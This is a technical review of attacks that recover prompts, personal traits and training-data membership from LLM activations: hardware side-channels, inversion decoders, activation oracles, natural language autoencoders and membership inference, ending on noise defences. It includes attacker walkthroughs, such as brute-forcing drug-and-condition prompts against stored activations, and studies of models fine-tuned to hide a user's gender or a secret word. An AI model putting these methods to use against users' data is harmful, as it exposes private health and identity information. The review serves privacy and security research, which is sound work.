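Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, obtained a hidden state without access to the software. They placed a magnetic probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B. A neural network estimated the 2,048 numbers of the final hidden state from the electromagnetic signal during the output step, and T5 then turned this estimate into a prompt. They trained T5 on about 2.6 million prompts and states, which they could generate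 on their own computers because Llama's weights are public.

Over 1,024 test prompts, the recovered text had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original, and 88.7% of the recovered prompts contained the sensitive keyword. The recovered prompts paraphrased the originals. For example, an instruction to say only the words "hello coping" came back as an instruction to write "hello coping" once, with no extra words. Among the failures, "influenza" became "influen" and "sadness" became "sleep".

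These prompts were much easier to recover than real questions. Each was a short instruction to repeat a given word, and the stolen state was the one from which the model was about to output that word. Alhalawani and colleagues identified the word more often, 94.3% of the time, by simply multiplying the estimated state by the public output matrix. The 88.7% rate therefore largely measures how well the state predicts the next word, rather than how much of the earlier text it retains.

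For the lithium question, the corresponding state would predict the first word of the answer, which might not be "lithium" or "bipolar". The electromagnetic estimate was also much less accurate for words outside the 50 in its training data. For those words, the right token was among the 100 most likely in 67% of cases but never in the top five. The study shows that a hidden state can leak through hardware, but *Rep2Text* is better evidence of how much ordinary text a single state reveals.

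### How the attacks compare

The scores below can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers used different measures, models and texts. The SIPIT result comes from Słowikowski and Majewski's rerun.

| Attack | Access needed | Model and layer | Prompt length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Weights | Llama-2-7B, layer 2 of 32 | Up to 63 tokens | 52.6% exact, F1 88.2 |
| TBS | Weights | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 of 32 | 4,112 tokens (one prompt) | F1 86.9 |
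| Qu and colleagues | Weights | Llama-65B, layer 60 of 80 | Airline reviews | 88.4% token accuracy |
| ActInv | Weights | Qwen3 and Falcon3, layer 5 | 36 and 112 tokens on average | Precision 95.7–100% |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 10 tokens | 97.5% exact |
| SIPIT | Weights | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 10 tokens | 100% exact |
| Qu and colleagues, unknown adapters | Public base weights | Guanaco-65B, layer 60 of 80 | Airline reviews | 85.4% token accuracy |
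| TBS on an imitation | Public base weights and queries | Medical Llama-3-8B, layer 16 of 32 | Mental-health messages | F1 43.4 |
| T5 decoder | Queries that return activations | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 of 32 | About 1,000 tokens | F1 81.6 |
| *Rep2Text* | One state, plus training pairs | Several models, last token | 16 tokens | About half the tokens |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Electromagnetic signal and public weights | Llama-3.2-1B, last layer, one state | One-sentence instructions | Keyword in 88.7%, wording paraphrased |

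## Interpretability tools that turn activations into text

Zhao and colleagues built *Rep2Text* to recover a prompt from its last hidden state. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have built similar tools for other purposes, such as finding out why a model gave a strange answer. These tools rarely return a prompt word for word, but some need only one activation, and they can reveal things about users that the prompt doesn't state.

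The main kinds are listed here from least to most revealing, with invented examples of what each might return for the hidden state at the end of the lithium question:

| Tool | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Probe for mental-health content | 0.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | "Psychiatric medication" 8.1, "drug safety" 6.4 |
| Activation oracle, asked about the user's health | "The user takes medication for a mood disorder." |
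| Natural language autoencoder | "A patient's question about combining medicines, mentions 'bipolar', answer about a painkiller expected next" |

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers find the weights w and the offset b by fitting the probe to activations from texts with and without the property. A mental-health probe would reveal the general subject of the lithium question, which is sensitive in itself, but not the name of the drug. Nobody could reconstruct a sentence from one score, but someone with the model and the probe could compute the score for a guessed prompt and check whether it matched the original to the last decimal place.

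A linear probe can read a trait only if the model represents it along a consistent direction. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports such directions for social and demographic traits, even when the text only hints at them. Each probe covers one trait, but running one takes very little compute, so someone with a file of activations could apply dozens and build a profile of each user.

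A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the weights aᵢ equal to zero

Researchers then name each direction, or "feature", after what the texts that activate it most have in common. These names aren't always reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and that a name may describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

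Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether SAEs can reveal a user's gender. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to answer as if every user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then ranked the features by

score(f) = average weight of f in the prompt × log(1 / how often f is active in general)

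so that features active in almost any text came out low. In one example, chosen for its clarity, features related to women stood out while the model wrote that it had no information about the user's gender. This is weak evidence about real users, though, because the gender came from the fine-tuning and was the same in every conversation. The SAE didn't have to pick it up from anyone's prompt.

If an SAE log includes each feature's weight as well as its topic, anyone with the dictionary can add up the weighted directions to approximate the activation. The approximation would probably be too inexact for SIPIT, but a trained decoder might still recover text from it.

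Reducing an activation to a few concepts doesn't necessarily remove information about the user's personal traits. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) passes each activation through a sparse list of learned concepts before a second model answers questions about it, and the answers can still reveal these traits.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and put one placeholder token in front of it for each activation. Early in the oracle's own computation, they add the activation v to the state h at its placeholder:

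h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their oracles on about a million examples. Some ask about the target model's system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), about 600,000 ask for words that came before or after the activations, up to 20 tokens at a time. Researchers like this task because they can generate as many examples as they need from unlabelled text.

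Predicting the earlier tokens is a form of inversion, and a co-author calls it the "text inversion" task in an online discussion of *Activation Oracles*. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on an H100 chip, and an attacker wouldn't have to repeat the training, because Karvonen and colleagues have released their trained models.

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on the model's own reasoning text. The oracle predicted the preceding tokens with an F1 of about 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model that saw only the words at the selected positions. For the following tokens, the scores were about 38% and 29.8%. The oracle recovers a good deal of earlier text from the activations, but much less than SIPIT or a decoder trained only for recovery. Because the test used the model's own reasoning, these figures may not carry over to names and numbers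 in a user's message.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model:

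1. The activation verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word and writes a description z.
2. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and tries to rebuild h.

They train both to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to good reconstructions.

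Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This doesn't mean that anyone could recover 60% to 80% of the prompt, because FVE compares vectors, not words. Changing "lithium" to another drug might barely affect the score.

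The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

### When descriptions quote the prompt

The verbalizer could achieve a low loss by copying the prompt, since the reconstructor could then compute nearly the same activation from the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and partly observe it, in that the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context verbatim, although this does not dominate. The verbalizer may have learned some of this copying from the Opus summaries, because the instructions for writing them encouraged specific examples from the text.

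Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that full inversion is impossible by construction, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts were longer. But this limit doesn't protect short prompts, since a 500-token description has room for the lithium question 45 times. In a longer conversation, every token has its own activation and can get its own description, so quotations from many descriptions could together reproduce much of the text.

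In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how much NLAs quote the source text, using versions they trained for Qwen3-8B. On average, a standard description shared 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text, which could easily be an ordinary phrase. They also trained a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions shared 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, about the length of the whole lithium question.

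Another test by Bazzani and Mossing suggests that NLAs might learn to quote because copying a few nearby words can achieve most of what the training rewards. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that reads 12 activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise think that full copying could emerge with enough further training.

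Some interpretability training directly teaches models to reproduce text from activations. In "past lens" training, a model receives an activation and learns to reproduce the preceding 1 to 50 tokens, with the number chosen at random. This is almost the same task as in *Rep2Text*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to prepare models for answering questions and found that it often worked about as well as NLA training, with less compute. But on one test, models that had seen two or three million of these examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question, which made them behave like an inversion attack even though nobody had intended to build one.

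### Answers based on recovered text

Researchers want to know whether an oracle's answers draw on more than the words of the prompt. If an oracle says that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected uncertainty in the activations, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the nearby text and made a reasonable guess. Jakkli and colleagues call the second possibility text inversion.

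Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle with 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which Qwen3 had written while solving maths problems. The problem was either complete or missing a necessary figure. The words at the selected positions were the same in both conditions, but the activations differed because the earlier text differed. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. In another test, they edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered its answer for a different reason. Whenever the oracle identified the new reason correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before the selected position.

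In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also treat text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating these tools. They try to avoid it by training the tools on questions about what the model will write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far.

Text inversion is also a privacy problem because it reveals part of the prompt to someone who has only the activations. A researcher who already has the prompt learns little from an answer based on recovered text, so an oracle can fail as an interpretability tool and still leak data.

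Text inversion doesn't explain every result. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. The models received identical prompts containing none of the three words. The NLA descriptions named the model's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

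The verbalizers in this test were trained on the original models, not the fine-tuned ones, so an attacker might be able to use a public verbalizer on a company's private version of an open model. Trained NLAs are available for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles similarly recovered biographical facts that models had learned in fine-tuning, even though the prompts didn't mention them. Activations may therefore reveal something about a model's training data as well as its current user.

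A verbalizer can describe each saved state separately, so unlike a token-by-token search, it works on logs with long gaps. Torrielli and colleagues looked for descriptions that mentioned a threat, such as a hidden instruction in a document. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them. They chose the positions based on the structure of the chat, so a log with arbitrary gaps might reveal less.

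### Traits that the user didn't state

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, NLA descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it, so someone without the text can learn these traits. The tests don't show that NLAs find anything a careful reader would miss because, as the researchers note, a language model with the full text would probably also score well.

Bazzani and Mossing made the task harder by removing documents that stated or directly implied the answer. They used 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages and 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups. An NLA described the activations at five random positions in each essay and eight in each blog post. Qwen3-8B then guessed the writer's native language or age, once from the text and once from the descriptions, for each of 32 wordings of the question. The guesses from the descriptions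 were more accurate than those from the text for almost every wording.

This suggests that Qwen's activations contain more information about the writer than its answers do. It doesn't mean the activations reveal more than the text, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen by reading the documents. Still, deleting every sentence in which users mention where they come from wouldn't keep their native language out of the activations.

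In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce trained decoders specifically to answer questions about the user. They used tens of thousands of artificial conversations covering 74 attributes for training, and kept gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status for testing. On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly.

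An accuracy of 61% is weak evidence about any one person, since guessing would be right about half the time if men and women were equally common. But the decoder had no training examples for gender. Someone with a decoder like this could ask about a new trait without the labelled examples that Song and Raghunathan's attackers needed.

The decoder was better at predicting what the model assumed about the user than what was true. Choi and colleagues identified these assumptions by asking the model to write a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary for the user and checking which gender it used. The decoder's answer matched that gender 73% of the time. A decoder can therefore read the activations correctly and still give a false answer about the person when the model has guessed wrong.

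Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, NLA descriptions repeatedly presented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. They traced the behaviour to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a log, these descriptions would have looked like evidence of the user's background.

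The oracle may also make an inference that the target model hasn't made. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles describes a model that has picked up several clues about a user without combining them. An oracle might combine them and answer that the user is Irish. Researchers can't take such an answer as evidence of what the target model represents, but the privacy risk to the user is much the same whichever model made the inference.

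### Invented details

NLA descriptions capture themes better than details. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentioned a campus event about Korean, but named Berkeley and Loyola instead of Cornell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims in NLA descriptions at a substantial rate, which changed little during training. Oracles have similar problems. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of their oracle's answers as vague or generic, and the more specific answers were often wrong.

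An NLA's reconstructor is not much help in checking the details of a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The reconstructor picked the correct description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the correct description in a single claim, it picked the correct one only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the paper treated the verbalizer's own descriptions as correct, and some probably contained errors already.

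By this measure, a reconstructor could easily tell the lithium question from one about tax, but might not tell it from the same question about aspirin. This limitation does not protect against someone with the model's weights, who can run both versions of the prompt and compare the states directly.

Attackers can also filter out many of the errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times per case. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least 80% of the answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

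An oracle can also detect more than its written answer shows. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to any question. In a test of whether a model was deferring to its user's opinion, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when they scored each case by comparing the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", a random case with deference ranked above a random case without it 83% of the time. An attacker with thousands of activations could use such probabilities to pick out the users most likely to have a certain trait.

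However, repeated sampling can't correct a mistake made by the target model. The claim that the user was Russian recurred across many tokens, so it would have passed a consistency test. Questions can also introduce errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an oracle can build a false answer around a cue in the question, so asking whether someone has a psychiatric condition might produce a plausible but false diagnosis.

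Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that invented facts in the descriptions are easy to catch by checking the original text. A researcher who has the conversation can do this, but a reviewer who is given only the descriptions, to protect the user's privacy, cannot. The reviewer might see a false diagnosis or nationality attached to a real account and have no way to correct it.

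Better training may reduce these errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, the Korean event was now described as likely in a "university setting". Vague descriptions protect users better, but auditors want accurate, specific ones, so these tools will probably leak more as they improve.

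No published study appears to measure how often these tools recover names, diagnoses or account numbers from real users' activations. The closest measurements are Jakkli and colleagues' F1 of 45% and Bazzani and Mossing's counts of quoted tokens, and neither reports personal data separately. A direct test would be fairly easy to run on the open models with public NLAs. Researchers could follow Morris and colleagues in using hospital notes with invented patient names, then count the correct and false names and diagnoses in the descriptions. They would need to compare both counts with the guesses of a language model that had seen no activations.

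## Testing whether a text was in the training data or the logs

An attacker who already has a text, such as the lithium question in a leaked email, may want to know whether a hospital trained its chatbot on it or whether a user ever typed it into the chatbot. These two questions need different evidence. Training changes a model's weights, so the attacker can look for traces in how the model handles the text. To find out whether a user typed it, the attacker needs an activation that someone stored at the time, because answering a prompt doesn't change the weights.

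### How membership tests work

A membership test gives each text a score and predicts that it was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token on average:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they trained on, but also on any text that is easy to predict. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares the plain loss with four refinements. Three correct for how predictable the text is: one divides the loss by the text's compressed file size, another subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, and the third compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies. The fourth, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the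 model assigns a low probability.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An attacker who wants to make a confident claim about one person cares more about the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of members the test finds when the threshold is strict enough to flag only, say, 1% of non-members.

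### Hidden states and attention patterns

Two newer tests use the model's internal states instead of its loss. The attacker needs the model's weights, or some other way to see its internal states, along with some texts already known to be in the training data and others known not to be. They don't need anyone's stored activations, because they run the candidate text through the model themselves.

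In *LUMIA* (2024), Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues average the hidden states of a text's n tokens at each layer:

A(x) = (1/n) Σ a(tⱼ)

They then train one classifier per layer on these averages and report the layer with the highest AUC. They call the classifiers linear probes, but the classifiers are small neural networks. They tested two open model families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion). Most tests used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The AUC was on average almost 16% higher than that of earlier methods, but this average includes comparisons with weak methods as well as the best one.

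Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, use attention weights and measure how these change from one layer to the next. One of their measures is the average position that token i attends to:

cᵢ = Σⱼ j · Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. If the final question mark in the lithium question gave half its attention to "lithium" (position 3) and half to "ibuprofen" (position 9), its average position would be 6. If it attended only to "lithium" in the next layer, the average would move by three positions. Zaree and colleagues also delete tokens, replace tokens or add an unrelated passage at the start, and measure how much the attention weights shift. A classifier combines these features.

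The tests covered models with 1.4 to 66 billion parameters. On 32-token Wikipedia extracts with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the version that alters the text reached an AUC of 0.996 and found 87.9% of the extracts that were in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The plain loss test had an AUC of 0.676 and found 4.8% at the same false-positive rate.

It is less clear why this works. Zaree and colleagues first write that altering a text should shift the attention weights more for members, since the model hasn't seen the altered text. Later they write that the weights shift more for non-members. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the difference comes from memorisation.

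### Dates and topics instead of membership

The Wikipedia extracts come from the WikiMIA benchmark. Its members come from pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting when a text was written.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how large this problem is by using "blind" tests, which look only at the text and never run the model. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, checking the dates in each extract found 52.3% of members and a classifier that used word counts found 94.7%, while the best published attack at the time found 43.2%. Blind tests also beat the best reported attack on the other seven datasets in the paper.

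Choosing texts from nearly the same time doesn't fully solve this. One dataset contains physics, maths and computer science papers posted in February and March 2023. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a file name linked to a conference deadline.

LUMIA's AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA is weak evidence of membership, since a blind test reached 0.987. On another Wikipedia dataset with a gap in dates between members and non-members, LUMIA scored 0.93 and the blind test 0.80. But hidden states represent topic, style and period far better than word counts do, so a probe could beat a simple blind test without detecting any memorisation. A useful control would be to train the same probe on the hidden states of a model that had trained on neither group of texts. If the probe separated the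 groups equally well, it would have to be relying on differences between the texts themselves.

AttenMIA has the same problem on WikiMIA, and Zaree and colleagues report no text-only comparison.

### Results on better-matched texts

Duan and colleagues ran five tests on Pythia models using the Pile, a large public dataset with a random test set that Pythia never trained on. On these better-matched texts, none of the tests had an AUC above 0.6 for any model up to 12 billion parameters, except on code from GitHub. They suggest that a single document leaves little trace because developers train large models on so much text, often only once. They also suggest that the tests struggle because unseen texts overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the Pile's training data.

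They then kept only non-members with little overlap, and the AUCs rose sharply. LUMIA used the same benchmark, which allows a direct comparison on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia:

| Source of texts | Ordinary non-members: best of Duan's five tests | Ordinary non-members: LUMIA | Low-overlap non-members: best of Duan's five tests | Low-overlap non-members: LUMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
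| GitHub | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PubMed Central | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| General web | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ArXiv | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With ordinary non-members, LUMIA beats the best earlier test by at most about 0.02 on the four sources in the table other than GitHub. Its lead is larger on a set of maths problems, where it scored 0.60 and the best earlier test scored 0.51. The smaller leads may come from picking the best layer. The probe is tested on 400 texts, a fifth of the 2,000, so a useless probe's AUC would vary by about 0.03 from one split to the next. Picking the best of this model's 36 layers could raise it to between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on whether Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged their three repeats before or after choosing the layer. On medical papers from PubMed Central, the AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.98 when only the non-members change,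 so the probe seems to recognise unusual papers far better than it recognises papers the model trained on.

GitHub may stand out because of how the benchmark was filtered. The benchmark excludes texts that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, even from its "ordinary" non-members. Code is so repetitive that this rule probably removes many typical files and leaves the unusual ones. The same may be true of the maths problems, which overlap with the training data almost as much as code does.

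AttenMIA appears to do much better on this benchmark, with an average AUC of 0.87 on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, compared with 0.70 for the loss test. But Zaree and colleagues don't say which set of non-members they used. On the version of this model trained on deduplicated data, their loss test scored 0.87 on GitHub, while Duan and colleagues' scored 0.67 with ordinary non-members. Zaree and colleagues' non-members were therefore probably closer to the low-overlap set, and AttenMIA's advantage might shrink with ordinary non-members, as LUMIA's did on PubMed Central.

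*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It used OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is public, and matched texts from the training data with texts outside it by word frequency and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.50, no better than chance, so the matching worked at the level of individual words. Of 18 membership tests, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these was the model's loss on a text divided by the text's compressed size, which is among the oldest and simplest methods.

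The more effective tests did much better on some kinds of text than others, averaging 0.86 on three sets of curated maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. The overall average of 0.68 may be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues also discarded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that this kind of filter makes non-members easier to identify. A classifier based on word counts wouldn't detect this effect, because it ignores word order.

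*OLMo-Detect* doesn't cover tests that use internal states, so it doesn't show whether LUMIA or AttenMIA works. It does show a general weakness of trained tests. The best one's score fell from 0.68 to 0.61 when Shi and colleagues trained it on different kinds of text from the kind they tested it on. An attacker seeking a hospital's private data would rarely have labelled examples of that data to train on.

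### A stronger attack

These weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that there is little to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this with a much more expensive method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that each text is in the training data of some models and not others. The score compares how well the target model's loss fits each group:

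Λ(x) = p(loss on x | trained on x) / p(loss on x | not trained on x)

Because chance alone decides which texts are members, differences in date or topic can't help.

Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the target model was trained on a typical amount of data for its size, with each text used once, the AUC was never above 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Many predictions about individual texts would also flip if the same model were trained again with the data in a different order.

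LiRA's performance has been described as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve. That is reasonable for attacks that use the loss, but LiRA doesn't use hidden states or attention, so its performance sets no firm limit on tests that use them.

Training on the same data repeatedly makes membership much easier to detect. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for several passes on a few thousand patient messages could expose those messages far more than the results on web text suggest. The risk is especially high if the messages are short and similar in form, like the maths problems in *OLMo-Detect*.

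A successful membership test doesn't let the attacker extract the text. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, and 713 of them were members. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to produce even the easiest of those 713 to extract.

### How much a positive result tells us

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 messages, of which 1% were in the training data, and a test that flags 5% of these members and 1% of non-members. The test would flag 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 5% of the flagged messages (5 of 104) would be members.

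Even AttenMIA's best result wouldn't make the flags reliable here. If it really found 87.9% of members at the same false-positive rate, about 47% of flagged messages would be members. LiRA's most confident predictions were right 71% of the time, but half of the candidates were members. If only 1% had been members, the same predictions would have been right about 2.4% of the time.

For 90% of flags to be correct in the first example, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 18,000. WikiMIA is too small to measure a rate that low. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues' version has 250 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate means two or three wrongly flagged texts.

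The attacker may know more than this. If other evidence already makes it likely that the writer was a patient whose messages the hospital used, even a weak test adds to that evidence.

An attacker can also combine many documents that were either all in the training data or all left out, such as one author's articles or one patient's messages. Researchers call this dataset inference. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, averaging n of them gives

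AUCₙ = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC₁))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A test with an AUC of only 0.55 on one document would reach 0.90 with 100 documents and above 0.99 with 500. Small signals that reveal little about one message could thus expose someone who wrote hundreds. But pooling amplifies irrelevant differences just as much. If dates alone gave an AUC of 0.55, 100 documents would also produce 0.90 when none of them was in the training data. The attacker needs a comparison set that differs only in membership, which is hard to find for one person's writing.

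### Confirming a guessed prompt

Checking whether a stored activation came from a particular prompt is far more reliable than checking whether a text was in the training data. The attacker runs the guessed prompt through the model and compares the resulting activation with the stored one at the same layer and position. SIPIT and the attack by Thomas and colleagues recover whole prompts by repeating this comparison for every candidate token, so their results are good evidence that it works.

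Wrong guesses should almost never match, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons. Suppose one wrong guess in a billion matched and the right guess always did. If 1% of the attacker's guesses were correct, only about one match in ten million would be false. With the same share of correct candidates, 95% of the positive results from the membership test in the example above would be false.

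Unlike a token-by-token search, this test works on a log that keeps only the last state of each prompt, provided the attacker can guess the whole text. For example, an attacker could fill in the blanks in "I take … for …. Is ibuprofen safe?" with every combination of 300 drugs and 200 conditions. Running all 60,000 versions would take under five hours at about 40 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Thomas and colleagues' attack.

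The attacker doesn't need the weights if they can use a service that returns activations. But, as with the token-by-token search, they need the exact text that came before the message, and a mismatch between their model and the service's could make a correct guess look wrong.

A failed match is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. The user may have typed "bipolar illness" instead of "bipolar disorder", or the service may have changed its instructions. Membership tests can be just as sensitive to wording. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token of a training text with a random one, the plain loss test no longer flagged it as training data, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members.

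### Tools trained on users' activations

If a company trains a safety probe on its users' activations and gives someone else the probe but not the activations, the probe could still reveal something about those users. This risk is inferred from how probes learn rather than observed in a measured leak.

Take a linear probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty λ on large weights. If hᵢ is the activation of training example i, yᵢ its label (0 or 1) and pᵢ the probe's final prediction, the trained weights satisfy

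λw = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

The probe's weights are a weighted sum of the training activations. Each example usually contributes very little when there are a million of them, but one user's activation could make up a noticeable part of the sum when there are only a few dozen. An attacker with the model could run a message they suspect was in the training data and check whether its activation points in an unusually similar direction to the weight vector w, or whether the probe is unusually confident about it. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any set of labels on a few thousand examples, so it could realistically be overconfident on its training data.

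Activation verbalizers could leak more, because some are trained to reproduce the words around an activation. If those words came from users' conversations, the verbalizer would in effect be a language model fine-tuned on those conversations. An attacker could then apply the same membership tests to it, or try to make it repeat the conversations.

Measuring this would require controls that many membership studies lack. Researchers could train a probe or verbalizer on data from a random half of a group of users and test whether an attacker can tell the two halves apart. If they compared this year's users with last year's instead, the attacker could separate the groups by changes over time rather than by membership, as with WikiMIA.

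## Noise, compression and scrambling as defences

A company that has to send or store vectors can first add random noise, discard some of the detail, or scramble the numbers with a secret key. The altered vectors must still be usable for tasks such as searching documents or finishing the model's computation. Most of these defences stopped the attacks their designers initially tried, but did much worse against attackers who took the defence into account.

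### Random noise

In an early test on sentence embeddings, Morris and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise, scaled by λ, to each coordinate of GTR-base's vectors. With λ = 0.01, search quality over 15 retrieval tasks fell by only 2%, while the BLEU score of Vec2Text's reconstructions fell to 13% of its original value. They suggested this defence only against naive attacks. They had trained Vec2Text on clean vectors, and an attacker who expects noise can train on noisy ones.

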